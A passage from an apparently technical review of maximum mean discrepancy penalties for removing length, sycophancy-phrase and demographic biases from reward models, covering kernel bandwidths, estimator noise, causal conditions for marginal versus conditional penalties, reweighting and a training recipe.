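For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)), the derivative with respect to a is k(a, b)(b − a)/σ². Applying this to each term of the biased estimate that contains the output xᵢ gives

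∂MMD²_b/∂xᵢ = (2/(mσ²)) × [ (1/m) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)(yⱼ − xᵢ) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so the signs reverse. Every point in the other group pulls xᵢ towards itself, and every other point in xᵢ's own group pushes it away. The strength of each pull or push is the distance between the two points multiplied by their similarity. The pulls and pushes cancel where the two groups are equally dense around xᵢ. In terms of the witness function, the first group's points move down its slope and the second group's points move up it.

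In an example with σ = 1, the first group has scores {1, 2} and the second has {0, 1}. The first group's 1 has a gradient of 0.607, because its partner at 2 pushes it down and the second group's 0 pulls it down. The 2 has a gradient of only 0.135, because the push from its partner cancels part of the pull from the second group. The second group's 1 and 0 have gradients of the same sizes in the opposite direction, so they move up. If the scores follow gradient descent in small steps, each group ends with one score near 0.3 and one near 1.7, and the MMD is zero. The penalty has removed the difference between the groups but left a spread within each.

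### Choosing the bandwidth

The pull between two points at distance s is (s/σ²) exp(−s²/(2σ²)), which is strongest when s equals the bandwidth σ. Points much closer than one bandwidth barely affect each other because the factor s is small, and points many bandwidths apart barely affect each other because their similarity is almost zero.

A formula derived by Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, shows what this does to whole groups. For two groups of normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, it reduces to

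MMD² = (2σ/√(σ² + 2)) × (1 − exp(−δ²/(2(σ² + 2)))).

The table gives the slope of this expression in δ, which is the strength of the signal that pulls the groups together.

| Bandwidth σ | Slope, means 1 apart | Slope, means 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.00000000001 |
| 1 | 0.326 | 0.0000002 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Sum of the four kernels | 0.400 | 0.121 |

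With a very small bandwidth, the gradient is weak, and in a finite batch it is also erratic. At σ = 0.01, with eight scores in each group and means 1 apart, on average fewer than one of the 64 cross-group pairs lies within three bandwidths, so most scores receive no signal. With a very large bandwidth, the kernel is close to 1 − (a − b)²/(2σ²) for all the data, and MMD² is approximately the squared difference of the means divided by σ². The gradient then shrinks as σ grows and does not reflect differences in the distributions' shapes.

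The median heuristic, the usual default, sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. For scores with standard deviation 1 and nearly equal group means, this gives about 0.95, which is close to the best value of 1 for detecting a small shift. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out that the heuristic has little theory behind it and does badly when the groups differ on a scale far from the median distance. For example, Reddi and colleagues found that for Laplace distributions with shifted means and a Laplace kernel, bandwidths far above the median gave a more powerful test than the median did.

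Adding several kernels avoids having to pick one scale, since the gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients. The last row of the table shows that the sum has a usable slope at both distances. Li, Swersky and Zemel found that an equally weighted sum of five or more Gaussian kernels, with simple values such as 1, 5 and 10 for their bandwidth parameters, was enough for good results. They also minimised the MMD instead of its square, because the gradient of MMD² shrinks to zero as the groups come close, like that of δ² near δ = 0, while the MMD keeps a steady slope.

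One can also learn the kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q and the constant ε keep the kernel characteristic even if φ discards information. They train φ on part of the data to maximise the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation, which approximates the power of the test, and run the test on the rest. With 400 real and 400 generated images of handwritten digits, the learned kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time. A Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth managed 36.3%.

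A kernel that separates two groups well can still make a bad penalty. Suppose it gives 1 for any two points in the same group and 0 for points in different groups. MMD² is then 2, its largest possible value, but moving a point slightly doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues note that a generator far from its target needs a "weak" kernel to find a path for improvement. In *MMD GAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2017) trained a kernel adversarially with the generator. They could use smaller batches than a fixed Gaussian kernel required, but had to run a second optimisation inside the first.

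Wang and colleagues name Gaussian kernels as an example but do not report a bandwidth or whether they used the biased or unbiased estimate. The bandwidth alone can change the gradient by several orders of magnitude, so their values of λ do not carry over to another implementation.

### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the features

Multiplying every output by 0.1 has the same effect on the MMD as multiplying the bandwidth by 10. In the example with means 1 apart and σ = 1, this reduces MMD² from 0.177 to 0.0097, a fall of 95%, although the outputs predict Z exactly as well as before.

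If the penalty applies to the representation, the network can shrink the features without raising the Bradley–Terry loss. The final layer multiplies the features by its weights to produce the score, so features ten times smaller and weights ten times larger give the same scores and the same loss. If the penalty applies to the score, shrinking raises the loss. For the phrase-detecting model from the worked example, the loss rises from 0.500 at its best gap of 1.39 to 0.654 at a gap of 0.139. The higher loss discourages shrinking but does not prevent it, and a large λ will compress every score, including the differences that reflect quality. Tzeng and colleagues warn that too high a λ yields a degenerate representation in which all points lie too close together.

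The remedy is to make the penalty independent of scale, either by dividing the outputs by their standard deviation in the batch before applying the kernel, or by recomputing the median heuristic for every batch so that the bandwidth shrinks along with the outputs. In both cases the gradient has to pass through the scale factor. If the code treats the median as a constant, each step still pushes the features to be slightly smaller, the next batch's bandwidth cancels the resulting drop in the penalty, and the features keep shrinking.

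Even with normalisation, the network can lower the penalty without removing the difference due to Z. It can crowd unit-length feature vectors into a narrow cone. If the bandwidth follows the median distance, it can also enlarge coordinates unrelated to Z, which raises the median and makes the difference due to Z small by comparison. The spread of the outputs is therefore worth logging alongside the penalty during training.

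### Bins for a continuous bias feature

Response length can take hundreds of values, and a batch rarely contains two responses of the same length, so Wang and colleagues divide the range of Z into M bins and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. For length they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. For demographic terms they combined four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups into 60 bins, merging similar terms so that each bin would have enough examples for stable training.

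The penalty does not account for any dependence of the score on length within a bin. It also does not account for the order of the bins, so a discrepancy between the shortest and longest responses counts the same as an equal discrepancy between neighbouring bins. The paper gives no rule for placing the boundaries. Response lengths usually have a long tail, so many of the upper bins would be almost empty if all bins had equal width. If each bin held the same number of responses, the top bins would group very different lengths together.

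With M bins there are M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 bins and 435 for 30. Because the published penalty is a sum, the same λ applies to nearly ten times as many terms at 30 bins as at 10. The comparisons also overlap heavily. The squared distances between all pairs of M mean embeddings add up to M times the sum of their squared distances from their average, so the 435 terms together measure how far 30 embeddings lie from their average.

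### The noise floor in small bins

The length experiment used a batch size of 128. If that counts preference pairs, each batch holds 256 responses, or about 8.5 per bin if they are spread evenly over 30 bins. A conditional penalty treats chosen and rejected responses separately, which leaves only about 4.3 per bin.

Because it counts each point's similarity to itself, the biased estimate is above zero on average even if the bins do not differ at all. Let K = E k(x, x′) be the average similarity of two separate draws. For bins of m and n points with the same distribution, the self-comparisons raise the two within-bin averages by (1 − K)/m and (1 − K)/n, so the estimate averages

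(1/m + 1/n)(1 − K).

For normal scores with standard deviation 1 and a bandwidth of 1, K is 0.577, and the floor comes out as follows.

| Grouping of 256 responses | Responses per bin | Pairs of bins | Floor per pair | Floor, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bins | 25.6 | 45 | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| 10 bins, chosen and rejected apart | 12.8 | 90 | 0.066 | 5.9 |
| 30 bins | 8.5 | 435 | 0.099 | 43 |
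| 30 bins, chosen and rejected apart | 4.3 | 870 | 0.198 | 172 |

Wang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 100. For comparison, a model that has learned nothing has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693.

This floor depends on K, so it has a gradient, and the network can lower it by bringing all its outputs closer together, which raises K. The biased estimate weakens the push between points of the same bin by a fraction 1/m compared with the unbiased one (12% for m = 8.5 and 23% for m = 4.3), but leaves the pull between bins at full strength. Scores in different bins therefore attract each other even when length has no effect on them. The model can then reduce the penalty only by compressing its scores, which also weakens its response to quality. A scale-free kernel removes most of this pressure to compress.

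The unbiased estimate has no such floor, but it needs at least two points in each bin. If each of 128 chosen responses is equally likely to land in any of 30 bins, about two of the bins will hold one response or none, and the penalty has to skip them.

The estimate is also noisy. For two bins of 8.5 scores each, with means half a standard deviation apart, the true MMD² is 0.047, but the unbiased estimate varies by about 0.093 from batch to batch even when the bins do not differ. Averaging over all 435 pairs reduces this variation to about 0.018. If score and length had the correlation of 0.533 that Li, Cheng and colleagues measured on RM-Bench, the average MMD² would be about 0.13, well above the noise in a single batch. At a correlation of 0.1 it would be about 0.004, well below that noise. A weak effect can still shape the model, because the errors of the unbiased estimate average out over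 thousands of steps. The inward pull of the biased estimate does not average out, since it has the same direction in every batch.

These counts assume that the penalty uses the whole batch. Wang and colleagues split the batch across several GPUs with 16 items each and do not say whether they gathered the outputs before computing the MMD. If they did not, each GPU had 32 responses for 30 bins, or about one per bin. For two bins with one response each, the biased estimate is 2 − 2k(x, y), which penalises any difference between the two scores, whatever its cause. By contrast, Li, Swersky and Zemel compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 generated ones at each step.

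### Scores and long vectors

The convergence rate that makes the MMD look well suited to long vectors describes only the estimation error. Reddi and colleagues show that the MMD itself can shrink much faster than this error as the dimension grows. They increase the dimension while holding the KL divergence between the two distributions constant, so that the problem gets no easier or harder in principle. For normal distributions, this amounts to shifting only one coordinate. The power of the kernel test fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

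Their formula explains the loss. If each of d coordinates has standard deviation 1, one of them is shifted by δ, and the bandwidth is √d (the order of magnitude that the median heuristic gives), then MMD² is roughly δ²/(2.72(d + 2)). This is about the largest value that a Gaussian kernel gives at any bandwidth.

For a shift of one standard deviation, a single score has an MMD² of 0.177, about twice the batch noise of 0.093 for two bins of 8.5 samples. In a representation with 4,096 coordinates, the same shift in one coordinate gives an MMD² of 0.00009, and the noise is about 0.002, or 22 times larger. The biased estimate for this representation has a floor of 0.148. These figures assume independent coordinates. Real features are correlated, which lowers the effective dimension, so the loss of sensitivity should be less severe in practice.

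High dimension also limits which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) shows that in high dimensions the energy distance, which is the MMD for a kernel built from Euclidean distance, detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. This is because distances between random points become nearly equal, so the kernel works over a narrow range on which it is almost linear.

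Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, found that the usual MMD test can miss even a difference in variance. They drew 50 points per group in 50 dimensions and used a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic. The test had 91.2% power when every mean was shifted by 0.21, but only 7.1% when every variance was raised by 10%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Points in the wider group were less similar to one another and points in the narrower group were more similar, and these effects cancelled in the sum. As a penalty, the same statistic would do little to stop a representation's spread from depending on length.

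Maximum mean discrepancy works better as a training penalty when it compares features with fewer dimensions. Li, Swersky and Zemel trained one generator to match digit images directly and another to match the short codes that a separate network had learned for those images. The estimated log-likelihood of the test images was 147 for the first generator and 282 for the second. Tzeng and colleagues added a layer of 256 features and applied their penalty there instead of to the 4,096-feature layer below it.

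In a reward model, the shortest vector the penalty can be applied to is the score itself. Matching the full distribution of the representation is a stronger condition in theory, because a score computed from features independent of Z is also independent of Z. With only a few responses per bin, however, the gradient can hardly enforce this condition, and a small shift along the one direction the final layer uses is enough to bias the score. A penalty on the score acts only on that direction. It leaves information about Z in the other features, but this doesn't harm the policy as long as the final layer doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues describe matching the representation, but their printed objective applies the MMD to the score.

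## Which distributions the penalty should match

A marginal penalty, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional, compares the scores of all responses that have one value of the bias feature Z with the scores of all responses that have another. A conditional penalty makes this comparison separately among the chosen and the rejected responses, then adds the two results. The right choice depends on how Z came to be associated with the label, and the wrong one pulls the model away from the true reward. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked this out for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, and the causal case for an MMD penalty on rewards rests on their argument.

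### Counterfactual invariance

Let X be the text that a model reads, Y the label it predicts, and f(X) its output. Write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

with exceptions only on a set of texts that has probability zero. Suppose Z records whether an answer opens with "Yes, you are right." Then X(1) is the answer with that opening, X(0) is the same answer without it, and an invariant reward model gives both the same score. When Z is a person's race or sex, fairness researchers call this property counterfactual fairness.

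The definition compares versions of a text, but the data contain only one version of each. Deleting a fixed opening phrase is easy, but Wang and colleagues note that turning a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50 is much harder. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that every invariant model satisfies and that can be tested on ordinary data. They found that the output must be independent of Z, either overall or within each label, though a model can meet this condition without being invariant.

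### Three parts of a text

To find out which kind of independence applies, Veitch and colleagues split the text into three parts by their causal relation to Z and Y. In one of their examples, Y is whether readers on a shopping site vote a review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. The Z-free part is everything sentiment does not affect, such as the topic. The label-free part is everything with no causal link to the votes, such as a "great" or "bad" that tells the reader nothing useful. The shared part is linked to both. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful.

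The argument needs only that the Z-free part exists, which they prove for any Z with discrete values, and that a model is invariant exactly when its output depends on that part alone. Nobody has to identify these parts in an actual review. Each text belongs to a set of versions, one for each value of Z. Changing Z selects a different version but leaves the set unchanged, so the set is Z-free. An invariant model gives every version the same output, so its output depends only on the set.

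An invariant model's output is independent of Z whenever the Z-free part of the input is. But that part can be associated with Z in a data set even when neither affects the other.

### Confounding and selection

In some datasets the text causes the label, and in others the label causes the text. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the votes. A film reviewer forms an opinion of the film and then writes a text to explain it, so the star rating causes the text. Veitch and colleagues call prediction anti-causal when the label causes the text. In their film example the bias feature is genre, so a model that predicts the rating should not change its prediction when someone replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

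In either setting, Z and Y can become associated through confounding, meaning they share a cause. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Positive reviews would then get more votes even if sentiment had no effect on voting.

Selection, where Z and Y both affect which examples enter the data, has a similar result. Suppose a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies have that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts the rating in the data set, even if the two genres are equally good on average across all films.

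The association is purely spurious if the rest of the text contains no information about the label beyond what Z and the Z-free part together provide.

### Deriving the two conditions

The derivation uses d-separation, a standard rule for causal graphs. Two variables can be associated only if an open path of arrows connects them. A path is closed wherever two arrows meet head to head, as in talent → success ← luck. Holding fixed the variable where they meet, or something it causes, opens the path there. For example, talent and luck may be unrelated in the population, but among successful people the less talented ones have usually been lucky. Any other variable on a path leaves it open unless that variable is held fixed.

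When the text causes the label and U is a shared cause of Y and Z, two paths connect the Z-free part with Z:

- Z-free part → Y ← U → Z
- Z-free part → Y ← shared part ← Z

On both paths, the arrows on either side of Y point into it, so both are closed and an invariant output is independent of Z. Comparing only examples with the same label would hold Y fixed and open both paths.

When the text causes the label and the data went through a selection step S, there is the path

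- Z-free part → Y → S ← Z.

Because the data contain only selected examples, S is held fixed, which opens the path. Holding Y fixed as well closes that path, because Y is an intermediate step on it. But holding Y fixed would also open the path through the shared part, so the result requires the association to be purely spurious. Under that condition, an invariant output is independent of Z within each label.

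When the label causes the text, confounding and selection give the paths

- Z-free part ← Y ← U → Z
- Z-free part ← Y → S ← Z.

Conditioning on Y blocks both paths, so an invariant output is again independent of Z within each label. These results are Theorem 3.2 of the paper.

| How the data arose | An invariant output is | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label, confounding but no selection | independent of Z | marginal |
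| Text causes label, selection but no confounding, purely spurious association | independent of Z within each label | conditional |
| Label causes text | independent of Z within each label | conditional |

The theorem gives no condition for data in which the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, because holding Y fixed opens the path through U, and not holding it fixed leaves the path through S open.

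Imposing both conditions does not work either when Z predicts the label. Suppose the label is binary and the output satisfies the conditional condition, with distribution F₁ among examples labelled 1 and F₀ among examples labelled 0. If a share p of the examples with some value of Z have label 1, the output's overall distribution for that value is pF₁ + (1 − p)F₀. For two values of Z with shares p and q, the overall distributions differ by (p − q)(F₁ − F₀). If Z predicts the label, p and q differ for some pair of values, so the overall distributions match only if F₁ = F₀, which means the output carries no information about the label.

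### Other ways in which data become biased

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the theorem to measurement error, where the recorded label differs from the true one and Z affects the recording. Its example is a model that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. The data record only crimes that were reported and prosecuted, and police bias can make this more likely for one race. Under measurement error, an invariant prediction is independent of Z overall. When selection depends on the label, the prediction is independent of Z within each label. When selection depends on the inputs, as when a bank has records only of people whose finances led them to use it, the label is instead independent of Z among examples with the same prediction, which is called calibration.

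They tested this on census income data with a simulated protected class. They biased the data in each of the three ways and built a predictor that is invariant if the association is purely spurious. The table shows the remaining gap between the two classes on each measure.

| Source of bias | Gap overall | Gap within labels | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
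| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the invariant predictor has almost no gap on the measure that the theory predicts and a clear gap on the other two. Penalising either of those two gaps would push training away from the invariant predictor.

For other causal graphs, Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that an invariant output is independent of Z conditional on a valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that closes every non-causal path from Z to the output and contains nothing downstream of Z on a causal path. All the conditions in Theorem 3.2 follow from this rule.

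### Two cases in numbers

Two examples show what happens when the penalty does not match the data. In both, the bias feature is the opening phrase "Yes, you are right." and half of all answers are good. The true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, with or without the phrase.

In case A, labellers choose exactly the good answers. Someone then adds the phrase to 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The label comes first and determines how likely the phrase is, so in this case the label causes the text.

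In case B, the phrase is equally common among good and bad answers, but labellers like it. They choose a good answer with probability 0.9 if it has the phrase and 0.6 if it doesn't. For a bad answer, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. This is measurement error, since the phrase affects the recorded label but not the answer's quality.

| Share of good answers | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
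| Case A, all answers | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Case A, chosen | 1 | 1 |
| Case A, rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Case B, all answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Case B, chosen | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Case B, rejected | 0.14 | 0.31 |

For chosen answers in case B, the figures are 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69 with the phrase and 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86 without it. An answer without the phrase had to win on quality, so the chosen answers without it are better on average.

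Suppose a model has learned the true reward perfectly. In case A the conditional penalty is zero, but the marginal MMD² is 0.283 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Training can reduce the marginal penalty by making the score worse. If a good answer is worth one point more than a bad one, the average scores of answers with and without the phrase become equal when the model deducts 0.6 points from every answer with the phrase. The model would then have a bias against the phrase more than half as strong as its preference for quality.

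In case B the marginal penalty is zero and the conditional penalty is 0.043. That is smaller than the error in case A, but it pushes the model towards the bias the designer wants to remove. Among both chosen and rejected answers, those with the phrase have lower average quality, so the model can equalise the average rewards by giving them a bonus of 0.165 points. Without a penalty, a model fitted to these labels values the phrase at 1.79 in log-odds and quality at 2.60, so the phrase is worth 69% as much as quality. A strong conditional penalty that matched only the averages would cut this to about 16% but keep it from falling further.

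### The early stress tests

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers built from BERT, an early language model. They used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating (high or low) as the label. For each review they flipped a coin to set Z, and marked it by adding one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the". They sampled the reviews so that Z agreed with the label only 30% of the time, which made the ending a useful but irrelevant clue to the label. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one under the theory.

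The stress test was to swap the endings in each test review and count how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the model insensitive to the endings, but accuracy was then very low, as one would expect from case A.

A further experiment used a real bias feature, review sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. The researchers built one data set in which the text causes the label and one in which the label causes the text. In the first, they labelled a review helpful if its votes passed a threshold, and set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative reviews counted as helpful. In the second, the label was whether the product carried the tag "Clothing",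 and they sampled reviews to create an association between the label and sentiment. The stress test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa.

On both data sets, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the clothing-tag data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. The helpfulness data are closer to biased preference labels. The paper describes them as confounded, but the threshold depends on sentiment, so sentiment directly affects the recorded label, as the phrase does in case B. Under the theory, the marginal penalty is the right one in that case, and it did reduce sensitivity to the swaps.

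These tests were easier for an MMD penalty than reward modelling is, because the groups were larger. Each batch had 1,024 reviews, and the penalty split them into only four groups. The smallest had about 150 reviews in the data with added endings. In the length experiment of Wang and colleagues, a conditional penalty with 30 bins had about four responses per group. The adjective swaps change only part of a review's sentiment, so they can reveal dependence on sentiment but cannot rule it out.

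### Reweighting instead of splitting

The conditional penalty makes the groups smaller because it splits every batch by label. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid the split for data where the label causes the input. They give each example the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y) P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z),

and apply it to both the prediction loss and a marginal MMD penalty. The weights turn the training data into a sample from a population in which Z and the label are independent.

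In case A, good answers with the phrase and bad answers without it each have weight 0.5 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.625. Good answers without the phrase and bad answers with it are rarer, and each have weight 0.5 × 0.5/0.1 = 2.5. Among answers with the phrase, the good ones now have a total weight of 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25, and the bad ones 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The weighted share of good answers is one half both with and without the phrase, so the penalty on the true reward is zero.

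Weighting makes estimates less precise. In case A, an average over 256 weighted responses is about as precise as one over 164 unweighted responses. Weighting also requires every combination of label and Z to occur in the data, since no weight can restore a missing one. Makar and colleagues found that weighting alone gives the right model in the limit of unlimited data but a noisy one in practice, and that the MMD penalty stabilises it. Because the penalty can overfit the training data, they also discard any model whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and pick the most accurate of the rest.

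In one experiment, they trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the bias feature. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC on test data with the same association between sex and disease. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

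| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted loss, no MMD penalty | 0.86 |
| Weighted loss and weighted marginal penalty | 0.85 |
| Unweighted marginal penalty | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 |
| No weights or MMD penalty | 0.71 |

The marginal penalty should do badly here, because the disease causes the image. The conditional penalty is correct in theory, and Makar and colleagues attribute its poor result to small groups. In a batch of 16 where one example in ten has the label 1, the comparison within that label uses about two examples. In separate tests on bird photographs with a batch size of 16, models trained with the weighted penalty were far more accurate than those trained with the conditional one. Makar and D'Amour (2022) likewise report in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that such methods sometimes achieve independence within labels better than a penalty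 that targets it directly.

Label imbalance is less of a problem for reward models, because exactly half of the responses are chosen. But reweighting does not help if the causal assumption is wrong. In case B, the shares of good answers with and without the phrase were equal before weighting, and the weights change them to 0.42 with the phrase and 0.58 without it. This is the same gap of 0.165 that the conditional penalty produced. The same thing happens if a developer drops preference data until the phrase is equally common among chosen and rejected answers, and then adds a marginal penalty.

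### Applying the theorem to preference pairs

Wang and colleagues adapt the causal graph to reward modelling. The input T is a prompt and its response, R is the true reward, and L is the preference label, which depends on the true rewards through the Bradley–Terry model. They add an arrow from Z directly to L to represent labeller bias, and split T into three parts, as before.

With these arrows, the path from the Z-free part to Z is

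Z-free part → R → L ← Z.

The path is closed at L, so an invariant reward model's scores are independent of Z overall. Wang and colleagues derive this condition, but their text attributes the independence to the part of T that does not cause the label, whereas the argument needs the part that Z does not affect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also requires scores to be independent of non-causal features overall. It cites Veitch's theory for this but does not discuss the cases where the theory requires conditional independence instead.

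Wang and colleagues also test a conditional penalty, which their graph does not justify because holding L fixed opens the path. They use it because, in practice, what usually matters is whether the model can generate the chosen responses. But their graph does not describe all of their data. In the sycophancy experiment, they added the phrase mostly to chosen responses. This is case A, where the conditional penalty is the right one, and it was the more effective of the two there. That experiment supports the theorem, but it does not show that the conditional penalty suits data with biased labellers.

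Preference data also differ from labelled reviews because each label compares two responses, so a weak response can be chosen if the other was worse. This does not affect the marginal condition, which does not use labels. The conditional condition holds "chosen" fixed, which makes a response's quality statistically dependent on its partner's and, through the partner, on anything the two have in common.

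The prompt can affect both Z and quality. Suppose that hard questions draw long answers that are mostly wrong. Long answers are then worse on average, even though length itself does no harm, and a marginal penalty would raise their scores to compensate. The language model that wrote the answers can have a similar effect if stronger models write answers that are both longer and better. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, which assumes that Z shares no common cause with the part of the answer that Z does not affect. They warn that when there is a common cause, the penalty discards more information than it should.

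Under Fawkes and Evans's rule, the remedy is to hold the common cause fixed, for example by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt. Preference data sets usually have only two responses per prompt, which is too few to estimate an MMD. One could instead apply the penalty to the difference between the two scores in each pair, comparing pairs whose first response is longer with pairs whose second response is longer. Anything the prompt adds equally to both scores would then cancel. None of these papers tests this version.

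The marginal penalty can fail when the bias feature belongs to the prompt. In the experiments on concept words, the prompt contains a review and the two responses are "positive" and "negative", so both responses share the same Z, such as whether the review mentions food. Suppose a model gives 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative" if the review mentions food, and the reverse if it doesn't. Half of the scores are 1 in both groups, so the marginal penalty on the score is zero, although the model relies entirely on the bias feature. The conditional penalty can detect this. If some reviews that mention food are negative and all reviews that don't are negative, the chosen responses always score 1 in the group without food but only sometimes in the group with food. A model that always gives 1 to the correct response and 0 to the other has no penalty under either version, so the conditional penalty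 is the better choice for this kind of feature.

### Deciding from measured shares

Most real bias features probably combine cases A and B. Labellers tend to favour long answers, and good answers are often longer because they explain more. Suppose that 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones have the feature, and that labellers favour it as in case B. The share of good answers is then 0.60 with the feature and 0.40 without it. Among chosen answers, the shares are 0.77 with the feature and 0.80 without it. Among rejected answers, they are 0.20 and 0.23.

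The conditional penalty would now do little damage because the two influences nearly cancel within each label. This is true even though labellers are biased and the causal graph of Wang and colleagues implies that the marginal penalty is the right one. A causal graph shows only which influences exist, so it cannot show that they nearly cancel. Anthis and Veitch assume that exact cancellation does not occur, but influences in a real data set can cancel to varying degrees.

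A developer can measure these shares on a sample of answers whose quality someone has checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Telling 0.69 from 0.86 by three standard errors takes about 110 chosen answers with the feature and 110 without it. The marginal penalty is safe for the true reward if the shares match overall, and the conditional penalty is safe if they match within each label. If they match in neither way, both penalties will distort the score, and the one with the smaller mismatch is the better choice. The result holds only for the kind of prompt in the sample, because length may correlate with quality in mathematics but not in casual conversation.

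## The penalised reward-model loss

Whichever penalty a developer chooses, marginal or conditional, it enters training as one extra term in the loss. For a bias feature divided into M bins, Wang and colleagues minimise

−E[log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))] + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(p_m(r), p_{m′}(r)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over preference pairs. In the second term, p_m(r) is the distribution of scores among all responses in bin m, whatever their prompt and label. The paper defines MMD here as the squared distance, so the penalty is a sum of MMD² values. The sum runs over m and m′ separately, so it counts every pair of bins twice. Code that counts each pair once needs twice the λ to apply the same penalty.

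The conditional version keeps the first term and replaces the second with

λ Σ_{m,m′} [MMD(p_m(r | chosen), p_{m′}(r | chosen)) + MMD(p_m(r | rejected), p_{m′}(r | rejected))].

### Training, step by step

Wang and colleagues start from the base version of Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. These are the steps of their length experiment, with its settings:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the chosen responses for three passes through the data.
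2. Replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and attach small trainable matrices (LoRA, explained below) of rank 64.
3. Measure the length of every response and assign each response to one of 10, 20 or 30 bins.
4. Draw a batch of 128 and score the responses.
5. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss from the score differences within pairs.
6. Group the same scores by bin, compute the MMD between every two bins, add up the results and multiply by λ. For the conditional penalty, do this separately for chosen and rejected responses.
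7. Add the two terms, backpropagate, and update the trainable weights with a learning rate of 0.0001. Repeat from step 4 for four passes through the data.
8. Train the policy with PPO on the scores of the finished reward model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two narrow matrices. At rank 64, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable parameters, 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

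Only steps 3 and 6 use the bias feature, so the finished model can score a new response without knowing its bin. Length is easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues identify demographic terms by matching keywords, and their lists are crude. "Old" counts as a mention of the elderly, "sophisticated" counts as a mention of middle age, and "gay" and "lesbian" fall in the non-binary gender group. The penalty makes scores independent of these keyword groups, which may differ from the demographic groups the designer has in mind.

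The penalty weight varied widely between experiments.

| Experiment | Batch size | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | eight values from 0 to 10 |
| Length | 128 | 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100 |
| Concept words, marginal penalty | 64 | 0.5 (Yelp), 3 (IMDB), 1 (Amazon) |
| Concept words, conditional penalty | 64 | 0.1 (Yelp), 0.3 (IMDB), 0.1 (Amazon) |
| Demographic terms | not stated | 0.1 to 100 |

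In the concept experiments, the marginal penalty had five to ten times the weight of the conditional one, possibly because the concept word appears in the prompt, where a marginal penalty on the score can miss the bias entirely. For length, Wang and colleagues trained 15 reward models, one for each combination of five weights and three bin counts. They then trained four policies on each, with different KL coefficients, for a total of 60.

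### Representation or score

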